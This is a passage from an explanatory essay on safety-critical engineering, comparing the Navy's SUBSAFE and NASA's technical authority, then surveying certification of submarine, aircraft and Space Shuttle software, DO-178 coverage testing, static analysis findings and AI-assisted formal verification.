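The two organisations differed most clearly over who could relax a safety requirement. A manager in the Navy's submarine programme needs the technical authority's agreement. A NASA programme manager had full authority over technical requirements and could tailor them to the programme. In the Space Shuttle programme, the manager also chaired the board that decided on changes. The directors of engineering and safety made recommendations to that board but had no veto. If the manager rejected their advice, they could appeal to the head of their NASA centre.

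The Navy and NASA also meant different things by "requirement". The Navy tried to write the smallest set of rules that would keep a submarine safe and that builders could meet, and then insisted on them. NASA's requirements were closer to goals. Its engineers knew in advance that some designs would fall short, and the programme manager signed a waiver for each shortfall. NASA's team pointed out that this approach can work if people examine every waiver rigorously. But when waivers are routine, a new one doesn't alarm anyone.

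The team rated both the Navy and the Shuttle programme at 3 or 4 on NASA's 0-to-4 scale for how closely a customer supervises its contractors. NASA arguably had the better arrangement for software, because a separate centre in West Virginia managed independent checks of its flight software. Navy laboratories checked the critical steering software for the new Virginia-class submarines, but as part of the project team instead of reporting to someone above it. The Navy's separation of powers was therefore weaker for software than for pipe joints, at least in 2002.

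The 2003 team concluded that Naval Reactors was structured more like the Shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE, because it too settled technical disputes within its own chain of command. But its people behaved differently within that structure. Important decisions needed the agreement of every technical manager concerned, and if nobody disagreed, managers were supposed to look for objections. Naval Reactors also had advantages that NASA could not copy. It had built reactor plants to 27 designs and run them for 5,400 reactor-years. Its reactors usually give operators time to respond to a fault, whereas a fault in a Shuttle could quickly destroy it.

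### Columbia and the technical authority

In December 2002 the team wrote that its suggestions were "not meant to imply inadequacy of current NASA safety processes". It proposed an independent office to check compliance, but thought a central technical authority like the Navy's might not be practical for NASA. On 1 February 2003 the Shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch.

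The accident halted the exchange until mid-April. On 15 May, fifteen senior NASA managers attended a three-hour Navy seminar on the 1986 loss of another Shuttle, Challenger. It was the 143rd time the Navy's nuclear programme had run the seminar, which more than 5,000 of its staff had taken since 1996. NASA itself had no regular training course based on Challenger.

By July the team no longer considered a central authority impractical. It proposed a stronger engineering office at headquarters that would grow into a technical authority for all of NASA's programmes. It also outlined a decision process in which three managers would each hold a veto, and suggested trying a version of it for matters such as waivers.

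In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board used SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors as examples of how to manage dangerous technology, and recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority. The authority would own the technical requirements, rule on every waiver and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA and the Navy quickly arranged some forms of cooperation. They agreed that August to share information about suppliers, and in December to take part in each other's engineering investigations, according to a NASA news release (2003). The technical authority took longer to set up. In NASA's first version, the chief engineer issued warrants to individual specialists, much as the Navy does. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon moved most of this authority to the engineering directors at NASA's field centres, who were still outside the programme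 managers' chain of command.

An outside task group accepted NASA's plans for the authority before Shuttle flights resumed in July 2005. The accident board had required only a plan by then. Seven of the task group's members added a statement criticising the rigour of NASA's wider effort to return to flight.

In June 2006, Bryan O'Connor, the NASA head of safety who had signed the December agreement with the Navy, recommended against the next Shuttle launch because foam could still break loose from part of the fuel tank. NASA's chief engineer recommended against it for the same reason. Griffin overruled them. Both accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the Shuttle. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

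In 2006 the objections reached the top of the organisation and went on the record, which was better than what happened during Columbia's last flight, when managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damaged wing. The overruling doesn't prove that NASA had failed to copy the Navy, because a deadlock between a submarine manager and the technical authority also goes up to a more senior official. But the launch shows that even a formally independent authority depends on what the person above it is willing to accept. The safe landing doesn't show who was right about the risk, because shuttles had flown safely with foam loss many times before Columbia.

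### When the part is code

On an older submarine, the crew's controls move the rudder and diving planes through hydraulics. On a "fly-by-wire" submarine, a computer receives the crew's commands and moves the rudder and planes. The Seawolf class had a limited version that the crew could disconnect to fall back on hydraulics alone. The Virginia class was the first to rely mainly on computers.

Fly-by-wire steering brought software within SUBSAFE's scope, because a flooding submarine may need to steer its way to the surface. A Navy team studied how software interacted with the systems inside the SUBSAFE boundary and drew up ten rules for critical functions, such as manoeuvring and blowing the ballast tanks in an emergency. According to NASA's account, the overriding principle was that software must not be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew. The Navy also surveyed the aviation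 industry's methods, since aircraft makers had faced the problem earlier.

The Navy issued a requirements manual for these systems in 2004. Schaffer describes the aim as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the control system will neither cause an accident nor prevent the submarine from recovering from a flood or a jammed control surface. The certification programme works alongside SUBSAFE. It covers design, development, testing, first certification, maintenance and every later change, according to NAVSEA's *SUPSHIP Operations Manual* (2019), a handbook for the Navy staff who supervise private shipyards.

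The programme's equivalent of a SUBSAFE part is a "submarine flight critical component". Schaffer defines these as the electronic hardware and software that process safety-critical functions and data. A program that turns an order to change depth into a movement of the stern planes, and the computer that runs it, would presumably count. Components are therefore included because of the functions and information they handle, whereas SUBSAFE covers physical parts such as pipes and hull plates. The old methods carry over well to physical parts. For example, spare components arrive with a special code on the outer wrapping that shows which class of submarine they are for, so staff know to apply the extra controls.

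Code has no equivalent of a material certificate. Batches of steel vary in quality, so the certificate for a steel casting records where the metal came from and how a sample of it performed in tests. Every copy of a program is the same, so a fault in one is in all of them. Checking that a submarine has the right version is easier than checking an alloy, because a computer can compare the installed file bit by bit with the one the Navy approved, but a match doesn't show that the approved program is any good.

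The Navy doesn't publish the manual, so outsiders can't see which tests it requires, how much of the code those tests must exercise, or what evidence a small change needs. The best public substitute is the NASA team's 2002 description of Electric Boat's methods, which predates the manual by two years.

Electric Boat bought much of the software from other companies. Each supplier had to follow a development plan based on Electric Boat's template, covering testing, quality assurance, safety and version control. Suppliers also had to provide an early hazard analysis, test reports and agreed measurements of progress. Electric Boat's own software engineers worked at the suppliers' sites, and safety staff helped review every software product. Analysts worked backwards from possible accidents to the faults that could cause them, and examined the requirements, the design and any changes to either.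 Once the programmers had tested the individual pieces of code, certification began, and engineers tested the software together with its hardware.

NASA's team thought this was very rigorous and suggested that NASA copy the standard contract clauses and the template. But the team worried that software assurance was vulnerable to changes of personnel, because all of Electric Boat's software staff, including those who checked quality, worked under one vice president. The safety staff worked under a different vice president, and the team thought the separate reporting lines could cause confusion. The team also planned to discuss software with Naval Reactors, but had not done so by July 2003.

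Test reports and the laboratories' checks are product evidence, and most of the rest is process evidence. The Navy still called this objective quality evidence, though the meaning of the phrase had changed somewhat. An inspector can compare a pipe joint's ultrasonic reading with a limit proven in service. For steering software, however, NASA's team reported that the ship specifications the Navy gave Electric Boat contained little or nothing about software, and that the company wrote the detailed requirements itself. The Navy prescribes how to make pipe joints, but in 2002 it did not yet have enough experience with fly-by-wire to do the same for that technology.

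The rule about the crew keeping control may therefore matter more than any of the paperwork, since it limits the harm that bad software can do. But Schaffer's slides list "Computer Behavior drives Human Response" among recent lessons, and a crew with full authority over the planes can still steer the wrong way if the computer misleads them about what the submarine is doing.

A good safety record would take a long time to show whether the programme works. By the calculation in the opening section, even 300 submarine-years without an accident caused by the steering system would only establish, with 95% confidence, that such accidents happen less than once per hundred submarine-years. It would be much more useful to know how many faults the Navy's laboratories found after the suppliers had finished their own testing.

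### CYBERSAFE

The U.S. Navy's cybersecurity safety programme, CYBERSAFE, began on 21 April 2015. In a message to the fleet, the Navy gave three reasons for it: intruders had compromised Navy networks, the fleet had scored badly in cybersecurity inspections, and the Navy had found weaknesses in its ships, aircraft and weapons.

Like SUBSAFE, the programme was meant to protect a few things very well. Vice Admiral Ted Branch, who led the effort, told a conference that its requirements would be "graduated", with the strictest reserved for a "subset of critical components" (Breaking Defense, 2015). His staff's slides listed four critical areas, including the systems that a ship or aircraft needs to manoeuvre safely. This makes sense for an organisation with far more computers than it can defend equally well.

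CYBERSAFE's scope was still much wider than SUBSAFE's. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Cybersecurity Safety Program* (2016) set CYBERSAFE policy for both the Navy and the Marine Corps. The policy was meant to provide "maximum reasonable assurance" that critical information technology would survive and recover in a "contested cyber environment", meaning while under attack. The U.S. Navy's *Chief of Naval Operations Cybersecurity Safety Program* (2018) applied the same goal to industrial control systems, the computers built into ships and weapons, and ordinary information systems. Engineers can turn SUBSAFE's narrow aims into a list of valves and welds for auditors to check, but it is much harder to write such a list for "resiliency" across all these systems.

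The Defense Department already approved computer systems through its risk management framework, and the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5239.1D* (2018) stated that CYBERSAFE was "not a substitute" for that framework. The people responsible for a critical system therefore had to follow both sets of security rules.

In November 2023 the U.S. Navy merged CYBERSAFE into its general cybersecurity programme (U.S. Navy, 2023), and the separate instructions from 2016 and 2018 are now inactive. The merger might mean that special treatment for critical systems had become normal practice, or that those systems no longer received it. SUBSAFE remains a separate programme with its own certificate, which probably helps it resist budget and schedule pressure.

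The Navy's reasons for starting CYBERSAFE suggest two ways to judge it. If the programme worked, inspection scores should have risen faster for the critical systems than for everything else, and teams staging mock attacks should have found the critical systems harder to break into. The mock attacks would be better evidence, because a crew can raise its inspection score by preparing for the inspection.

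### What transferred

An organisation can draw a boundary, appoint an authority and schedule audits within a few years, mainly by writing instructions and hiring people. These are worth copying because they make it harder for a manager under pressure to let a problem pass.

Good requirements take time to develop, and the Navy has revised its own over decades. Columbia's final flight was only the 113th of the Shuttle programme, so NASA had much less experience to base its requirements on. A newcomer that copies the Navy's strictness straight away risks enforcing rules that are wrong or that nobody can meet. NASA's programmes had repeatedly faced requirements they could not meet, and had used waivers to get around them.

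Cybersecurity has a further problem that better requirements can't fully solve, because attackers, unlike seawater, search for weak points and learn new ways through sound defences. The Navy has good reason to keep trusting a certified joint that nobody has disturbed and that passes its inspections. But a computer system can become unsafe overnight, without anyone touching it, because someone has discovered a flaw. The owner then needs to change the software quickly, whereas re-entry control is meant to slow people down before they change anything. Boundaries are also less reliable, since an attacker may reach a critical system through an unimportant one connected to it.

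Auditors can still check whether the owner has installed the latest patches and closed off unneeded connections. But to learn whether the defences hold, the Navy has to hire skilled people to attack them, and it has to keep doing so because attack methods change and old results become a poor guide.

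## Certified aircraft software and the C-130J analysis

Aircraft makers were certifying critical software long before the US Navy wrote its rules for submarine steering. Their main guide is DO-178, which an industry body first published in 1982 and revised as DO-178B in December 1992 and DO-178C in late 2011. Outsiders know more about its effects than about the effects of most software standards, because Britain's Ministry of Defence had analysts examine the code of military aircraft after developers finished it. These aircraft included Lockheed Martin's C-130J, a military transport whose software also had to satisfy civil regulators.

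### Levels, records and reviews

DO-178 requires more work for software that could do more harm. Engineers assess the safety of the aircraft and then give each piece of software a design assurance level. The level determines how thoroughly the developer's tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect if the software fails | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
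| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people aboard | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount of the code |
| E | None | DO-178 makes no further demands |

DO-178B sets 66 objectives for level A, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D. Level A also requires more of the checking to be done by someone who didn't do the original work, but otherwise levels A and B are very similar.

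Developers have to keep records showing that they met the objectives. NASA's *Guidance and Control Software Project Data Volume 4* (2008) lists them: plans for development, testing, version control and quality assurance; standards for requirements, design and code; the requirements, design and code themselves; test cases and results; problem reports; indexes that identify the exact version of every file and tool; and a final summary that claims compliance. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, regulators usually check these records in four reviews, covering planning, development, verification and final certification. A project generally has to pass each review before it moves on.

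All this is expensive. NASA once followed DO-178B to build an experimental program, whose length Hayhurst's *A Study of Software Standards Used in the Avionics Industry* estimated at 1,500 to 2,000 lines. The records came to more than 1,000 pages. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that verification on commercial projects can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of development.

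### Testing a decision with three inputs

Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

At level A, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is compressed. These three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough to achieve the required coverage.

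| Test | Lever pulled | Wheels spinning | Gear compressed | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, so they show that the lever matters. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the landing gear. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions need at least 11 tests, while covering every combination would take 1,024.

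At level B, tests 1 and 2 would be enough, because together they produce both outcomes of the decision. If the programmer had forgotten about the landing gear, the code would pass both tests but fail test 4.

The level A tests can still miss a fault. If the programmer mistakenly wrote the "or" to mean one or the other but not both, all four tests would still pass, because none of them has the wheels spinning while the gear is compressed. Both conditions hold on almost every normal landing, and the software would then refuse to allow reverse thrust. The coverage rule doesn't require testing a normal landing, though any sensible tester would.

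### What British analysts found in finished code

The Ministry of Defence wanted more than testing for safety-critical software. Its Defence Standard 00-55, reissued in August 1997, let developers use either formal methods, which apply mathematics to show that a program is correct by design, or static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The standard also required testing, independent checks and a suitable programming language.

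Few projects chose formal methods, according to Andy German's *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), an article in the American defence journal CrossTalk. Some aircraft dated from the late 1970s, when the tools barely existed. Others used off-the-shelf components, for which civil regulators didn't require formal methods. The ministry therefore had to analyse code that developers had already written, often under DO-178B. German led a group at QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, that advised the ministry on certifying large military aircraft.

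One static analysis technique is data flow analysis, in which a tool searches for any path through the program that reads a variable before giving it a value. Tests could easily miss such a path because it might run only in rare circumstances. Another technique is semantic analysis, in which a tool works out the formula that connects inputs to outputs along each path, and a person compares the formula with the specification. Independent engineers also read the code themselves and found about 60% of all the anomalies that way.

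The analysts examined software for flight controls, engine controls, fuel management, anti-skid brakes and other systems, with programs ranging from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code. They found "no discernible difference" between level A and level B code, even though only the level A developers had to do the extra testing of conditions.

The extra tests may still be useful, because they may catch faults that static analysis can't. Level A software may also be harder to write, and if so, an equal rate of anomalies would mean that the extra work had helped. German doesn't say how many programs there were at each level, so the comparison may have been too small to reveal a modest improvement. The two levels also share nearly all their objectives, so the result can't show how certified code compares with uncertified code. But it is evidence against the natural assumption that level A code has noticeably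 fewer anomalies.

The analysts also found "surprising amounts of dead code" at both levels. Dead code usually means code that can never run, and tests that have to exercise every statement should expose it. Some developers may not have reached the required coverage, or may have explained away the gaps. A more innocent explanation is that the analysts used the term loosely, to include calculations that run but whose results the program never uses, which coverage testing wouldn't reveal.

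### Anomalies in half a million lines

German estimates that about 10% of a military aircraft's software, or roughly 500,000 lines, is safety-critical. About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. The table below applies German's rates to an aircraft whose 500,000 safety-critical lines are all written in one language. SPARK is a restricted version of the language Ada in which programmers add notes about what each part of the program should do, and a tool checks the code against them.

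| Language | Anomalies per 1,000 lines | Anomalies in 500,000 lines | With safety implications (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK, average | 4 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Ada, best (automatically generated) | 4.8 | 2,400 | 24 |
| Ada, average | 25 | 12,500 | 125 |
| C, average | 26 to 167 | 13,000 to 83,500 | 130 to 835 |

German puts the average cost of analysing an aircraft's finished software at under $13 million, or $26 a line. For the average Ada program in the table, that is at most about $104,000 per safety-related anomaly, which seems cheap if even a few of these anomalies could cause a crash.

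An anomaly is only something an analyst flagged as wrong or suspect, though, and it may never make the software fail. The 1% is also an average over all the languages, and the rate for each could be quite different.

Nobody assigned the languages at random either. A company willing to learn SPARK probably takes more care in other ways, and some programs are easier to write than others. The best C averages are almost the same as the Ada average, so the language isn't the only factor. Automatically generated Ada did nearly as well as SPARK.

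The comparison also favors SPARK because its tool checks for data flow errors while programmers are still writing the code, and the analysts later looked for the same kind of error. Some of the difference therefore arises only because SPARK programmers had already removed errors that the analysts would have found. Removing them still benefits the aircraft, but the table may exaggerate SPARK's advantage on errors that neither the tool nor the analysts could detect. German's group also had a professional interest in static analysis, and the article recommends both static analysis and SPARK.

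### The C-130J

Lockheed was already designing the C-130J's main software when Britain decided to buy the aircraft and asked for extensive static analysis. Lockheed responded by writing the important parts in SPARK. *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, which sold the language's tools, reports that engineers found one coding error within minutes of converting the code to SPARK, after a week of testing had missed it.

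After the aircraft was certified, another British company, AeroSystems International, analysed all of the aircraft's software. It found "significant, safety-critical errors" in code that had passed at level A, and no statistically significant difference between levels A and B. German's article cites a report on the same C-130J analysis and may include its data, so this finding doesn't independently confirm German's result.

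The brochure also states that the SPARK code had one tenth the error rate of the Ada code, which had one tenth the rate of the C code. German's averages show smaller gaps. Ada had about six times as many anomalies as SPARK, and C had between one and seven times as many as Ada, so C had between 6.5 and 42 times as many as SPARK, compared with 100 times in the brochure. Both could be accurate, because German combined results from many programs, while the brochure describes one aircraft. The brochure's ratios are closer to German's worst cases, which were 500 anomalies per thousand lines for C and 50 for Ada.

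Besides changing the programming language, Lockheed wrote the requirements as mathematical tables, which make it easy to see whether every combination of inputs has an answer, and built the design from standard templates. A paper attached to the brochure, by an engineer from each company, says the table method suits systems with many inputs and outputs and fairly simple relationships between them. The C-130J's main software fit that description because much of its work was passing data between devices. A project with more complicated calculations might benefit less.

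### Why so few faults cause accidents

At first sight, the British results seem to conflict with aviation's safety record. Moy and Ledinot report that faulty implementation of software requirements caused no deaths between 1992, when DO-178B was introduced, and 2013. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute no modern aircraft accident to failed verification, and they find this record notable because they consider the industry's methods "quite elementary".

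The two sets of evidence are compatible if most faults almost never cause harm. Suppose an airliner has 125 safety-related anomalies and a perfect record over as many flights as the Airbus A320 family. As in the opening section, its failure rate would then be below about one in 20 million flights, so each anomaly would cause, on average, less than one failure in 2.5 billion flights.

Earlier NASA research helps explain how this could be. Between 1977 and 1994, the agency ran a series of experiments in which programmers independently wrote programs from the same specification. NASA reported that the faults in these programs produced errors at widely different rates, and that one fault could hide the effects of another. Pilots and backup systems also handle many software failures before anyone gets hurt.

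So a count of anomalies is a poor guide to the number of accidents, but it may still be a fair measure of how careful the developers were. A fault that is harmless on one aircraft may become dangerous when the code is reused on another, because the input that triggers it may never occur on the first aircraft but occur every day on the second.

### NASA's experiment with DO-178B

Hayhurst, who led the last of NASA's experiments, complained in 1994 that industry had accepted its software standards on the basis of intuition and anecdote. To gather better evidence, the experiment would have teams follow DO-178B exactly while NASA recorded every problem they found and how they found it.

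The software had to control a spacecraft's final descent to a planet's surface. NASA based the requirements on a simulation of its 1970s Viking missions to Mars and treated the software as level A. *An evaluation of a DO-178A software development process* (Shagnea and Hayhurst, 1991) describes an earlier phase with three teams. Money ran short, and only two teams finished under DO-178B. NASA named their programs Mercury and Pluto. A simulator would run the finished programs side by side, and engineers would investigate every disagreement.

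The Mercury team issued 30 problem reports.

| How the problem came to light | Reports |
|---|---|
| Design reviews | 21 |
| Changes to the specification | 4 |
| Code review | 2 |
| The programmer noticed it while writing code | 1 |
| Tests based on the requirements | 1 |
| Tests based on the structure of the code | 1, which turned out not to be a problem |

Pluto's history was similar, with only the last six of its 28 reports concerning the source code.

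The table can't show how many faults each method found, because one report could cover several problems, especially in the early reviews, when the team combined them to save paperwork. Reading the design looks far more productive than testing the code partly because the reviews came first and had the most problems to find. The teams also started from designs that another organisation had produced years earlier, and had so much trouble with them that each program needed two full design reviews.

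The structural tests, which took Mercury up to level A's standard of coverage, found no real faults. This fits the British comparison of levels A and B, although Mercury is only one small program. The tests might have found some faults in a program that hadn't already been through so many reviews.

The specification needed 37 changes during the project. One of the last changes corrected two tables that could have made a program take the square root of a negative number. Both programs were written from this specification, so if both had followed the uncorrected tables, they would have made the same mistake and the simulator would have detected no disagreement. Separate mistakes also tend to coincide. Prokop, a NASA engineer, cites an experiment by Brilliant and colleagues in which programs written from one specification failed together much more often than they would have by chance.

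Hayhurst acknowledged that a simple case study cannot evaluate a whole development process. A proper trial would need many teams, some working without the standard, and would cost far more. The project had an unintended benefit for the Federal Aviation Administration, which uses NASA's records to train people in auditing because real DO-178B records are commercial secrets. NASA says novices produced its records, so there are "plenty of flaws to find".

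A National Research Council committee reviewed the wider evidence in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) and found too little data on software failures to tell which development methods work. It accepted that aviation had an excellent record, but suspected that the careful culture a strict standard encourages might have contributed more to this than particular tests did. It was much less impressed by the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying software security. The committee wanted developers to support their claims about a system with evidence from both testing and analysis.

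If the committee was right about culture, that would explain the similarity between levels A and B, because the same companies write both kinds of code and their engineers are just as careful on level B projects. It would also mean that a company that adopts the tests without the culture shouldn't expect aviation's results.

### Proof instead of testing

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. German describes one method, which starts from the result the program should produce and works backwards. Suppose a routine adds 5 degrees to the angle of a control surface, and the angle must never exceed 25 degrees. The angle must therefore be at most 20 degrees before the routine starts. If the specification guarantees this, the proof is complete, and it covers every permitted angle. In the reverse-thrust example, a proof would cover all eight combinations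 and expose the faulty "or".

The drawback of formal verification used to be the labour it required. German's figure was about five lines of code per person per day. At that rate, one person working 220 days a year would need about 450 years to verify 500,000 lines.

The best-known proof of a real system, that of the seL4 microkernel, was slower still. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs from interfering with one another. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that proving seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about two lines of C per person per working day. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the program, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

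Companies made proof practical by applying it selectively. Airbus used it in place of some unit testing, which checks individual pieces of code, for parts of the software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Engineers write down what each function needs and must produce, then use a tool to try to prove that the code complies. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, report that this takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes later changes easier to check. Airbus still tests the assembled software, whose higher-level requirements are written in ordinary language that a proof tool can't use. A supplement to DO-178C now officially allows developers to replace some tests with proofs.

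DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against hired attackers in a programme called HACMS, which began in 2012. Early on, the attackers easily took over an ordinary quadcopter. Later they spent six weeks on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot and that by then used seL4. The programme gave them control of the part of the computer that ran the camera, but they couldn't get from there to the flight controls. This is strong evidence, since the same kind of attack had succeeded against ordinary software. But the engineers had also redesigned the system to keep its parts separate, so the result wasn't due to the proofs alone. A hostile government would also have more than six weeks.

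### Proofs by AI

AI has sharply reduced the labour of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used the AI model Claude in October 2026 to prove properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries.

The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. A fuzz test can only show that a library didn't crash on the inputs tested. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements that the library cannot crash on any input below a certain size, and then proved them.

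The proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs of up to 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) gives an average of about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files.

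No person could read 180 million lines of proof, but a small program called a proof checker can go through every step and reject the proof if any is invalid. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued that this makes proof an ideal job for AI, since it doesn't matter if the model sometimes writes nonsense. Anyone with a computer can check a proof again, whereas an auditor can't repeat a steel test by reading its record, so a forged record can go undetected for decades.

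The checker can't verify that the statement is the right one to prove, however. It also relies on a "trusted base" of definitions and assumptions, such as a description of what each processor instruction does. When Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* applied the method to the mathematics in a research paper, a mistake in the trusted base made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim. Claude had also proved the stronger version. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people inspect the work, and recommends building one early.

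### What the proofs leave out

The proofs for the 123 libraries are much narrower than the one for seL4, which shows that the kernel does what its specification says. The library proofs show only that certain single-threaded programs won't crash, corrupt memory or fail one of their own internal checks. They would still hold for a library that always turned 3 April into 4 March. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) deals with this kind of mistake, where software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Such bugs rarely cause a failure that an automatic tool can detect.

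Claude produced a stronger proof for zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, by showing that it follows the published standard for the format. Most software has no such standard, so someone would have to write a specification before a similar proof was possible.

The proofs also depend on a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer, while most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors. This gap is already closing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof of a complete Linux program on x86 that experts produced with the help of AI. But any such proof assumes that the hardware's behavior matches the model. Proofs about aircraft software make similar assumptions about the outside world, such as the range of values a sensor can produce, and Moy and Ledinot stress that engineers must justify each one. They also point out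 that formal methods can't find every missing requirement.

This limits how far cheaper proof can improve aviation safety. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right that the accidents have come from wrong requirements, a perfect proof would only have shown that the software met those requirements. NASA similarly says in a 2023 engineering bulletin that software reflects a model of the world that nobody can fully prove. It recommends designing spacecraft to survive software errors, for instance by letting the crew override the automation.

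Ordinary software has more to gain from these proofs than aircraft software, because its developers do much less verification and attackers search for the memory errors that the proofs rule out. In aviation, the most valuable use of proofs that take little effort may be to find out what the existing rules achieve. A regulator could attempt the same no-crash proofs on a large sample of level A, B and C programs and count the faults that make the proofs fail. This would repeat the British comparison on many more programs and leave analysts much less room to disagree about what counts as an anomaly.

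## Space Shuttle software and process maturity ratings

The Space Shuttle needed constant steering during ascent and descent, and its computers did most of it. IBM wrote the main flight software, about 420,000 lines of code, and its team maintained it for three decades under a series of owners. The team recorded every error it found, so outsiders know unusually well how good the software was.

The US military wanted similar care from all its software contractors. It tried prescribing how they should work, and later used a scheme that rated them from 1 to 5. The Shuttle software project was the first to get a 5.

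### How the team changed a line of code

Four computers ran identical copies of the main software and compared results about 250 times a second, so the Shuttle could keep flying if one failed. This protected the crew against hardware failures but not against a programming error, which would be in all four copies. A fifth computer therefore held a smaller backup program written by another company, Rockwell. As of the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), no crew had needed the backup in flight.

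A NASA board ruled on every proposed change and every error report, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). Nobody could alter the code without a detailed specification. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) gives the example of adding satellite navigation, which affected 6,366 lines of code and took 2,500 pages to specify.

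Programmers inspected each other's work in formal meetings before handing it to testers, who reported to a different manager. The testers had to assume nobody had tested the new code and had to run every segment of it (Ogletree, 2001, *Space Shuttle GPCF*). An outside company, Intermetrics, also examined the software for the most dangerous phases of flight. A release took about three years from first proposal to the end of mission-specific preparations, so the team always had several releases under way.

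When anyone found an error, the team fixed it, worked out the cause, changed whichever check should have caught it earlier, and searched the rest of the program for similar mistakes. In one case, the Shuttle's robot arm stopped moving in a training simulation because of a rounding error. The team found the same kind of calculation in eight other places. Seven were harmless, but the eighth was used to point the main antenna and could have cut off communication with the ground.

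Like the Navy's shipyard at Portsmouth, the team avoided punishing people for mistakes. It also used its records to predict how many errors each release would contain. If the testers found fewer than predicted, everyone kept looking, because a low count could mean the tests were poor.

### Error rates and cost

*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reports that the software team had found 2,764 errors before the first flight in April 1981. Orr, who tested the software in those years, estimates that about 55 of them could have destroyed the Shuttle. By 1993 the team was finding 98% of errors before it released a new version. In 1996 Fishman reported that it was finding 99.9% before delivery to NASA, with 17 errors in the last 11 versions.

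Fishman also reports that each of the last three versions had one error, whereas a commercial program of the same size would have had 5,000. That comparison makes the team look better than it was, because most of the code in each version was old. Ogletree says a release typically changed 2 to 3% of the program, or roughly 10,000 lines, and that the team averaged fewer than 0.1 errors per thousand changed lines over the five years to 2001. That is about one error per release, so Fishman's single error was probably one in roughly 10,000 changed lines rather than one in all 420,000 lines of the program.

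The commercial figure, for which Fishman gives no source, amounts to 12 errors per thousand lines. If it is right, the Shuttle team was still about a hundred times better. (German's counts for military aircraft aren't comparable, because they include everything that looked suspect to an analyst.)

Fishman is wrong to call the software "bug-free". When the Shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986, the program still contained over 300 errors that people found over the next 25 years. A Communications of the ACM column, whose author also wrote a book chapter on the Shuttle's software, says such claims are untrue but calls the software a remarkable achievement.

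The team had about 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year in 1996. With one release a year, that budget came to about $3,500 per changed line. According to the National Research Council, NASA was spending well over $100 million a year on Shuttle software in the early 1990s, including the other software contractors and the main test laboratory. Few customers would pay this much, although Fishman argues that the most important habits, such as finishing the design before writing code, are cheap.

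### Errors that could have killed a crew

Orr counts 17 potentially fatal coding errors in versions the team had released. Some were caught before flight, others were in code that could not yet run, and six flew in working code.

| What the error could do | Introduced | Found | Flights at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze all four main computers if the third engine failed about a second after the second | Before the first flight | September 1981, by astronauts in a simulator | 1 |
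| Starve the steering thrusters of fuel if a second engine failed at the wrong moment during an abort | Before the first flight | March 1986, by IBM | 24 |
| Overwrite vital data in memory if the crew mistyped an entry | September 1983 | April 1986, by programmers | 14 |
| Mix ascent and landing programs during a rare kind of abort | Before the first flight | July 1986, in testing | 24 |
| Stop some of the computers after a communication fault | 1983 | October 1986, in a simulator | 17 |
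| Fail to adjust for an engine lost within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition | Before the first flight | April 1988, by another contractor reading the code | 24 |

(Orr's lists omit the seventh flight, probably by mistake, so each 24 should be 25.)

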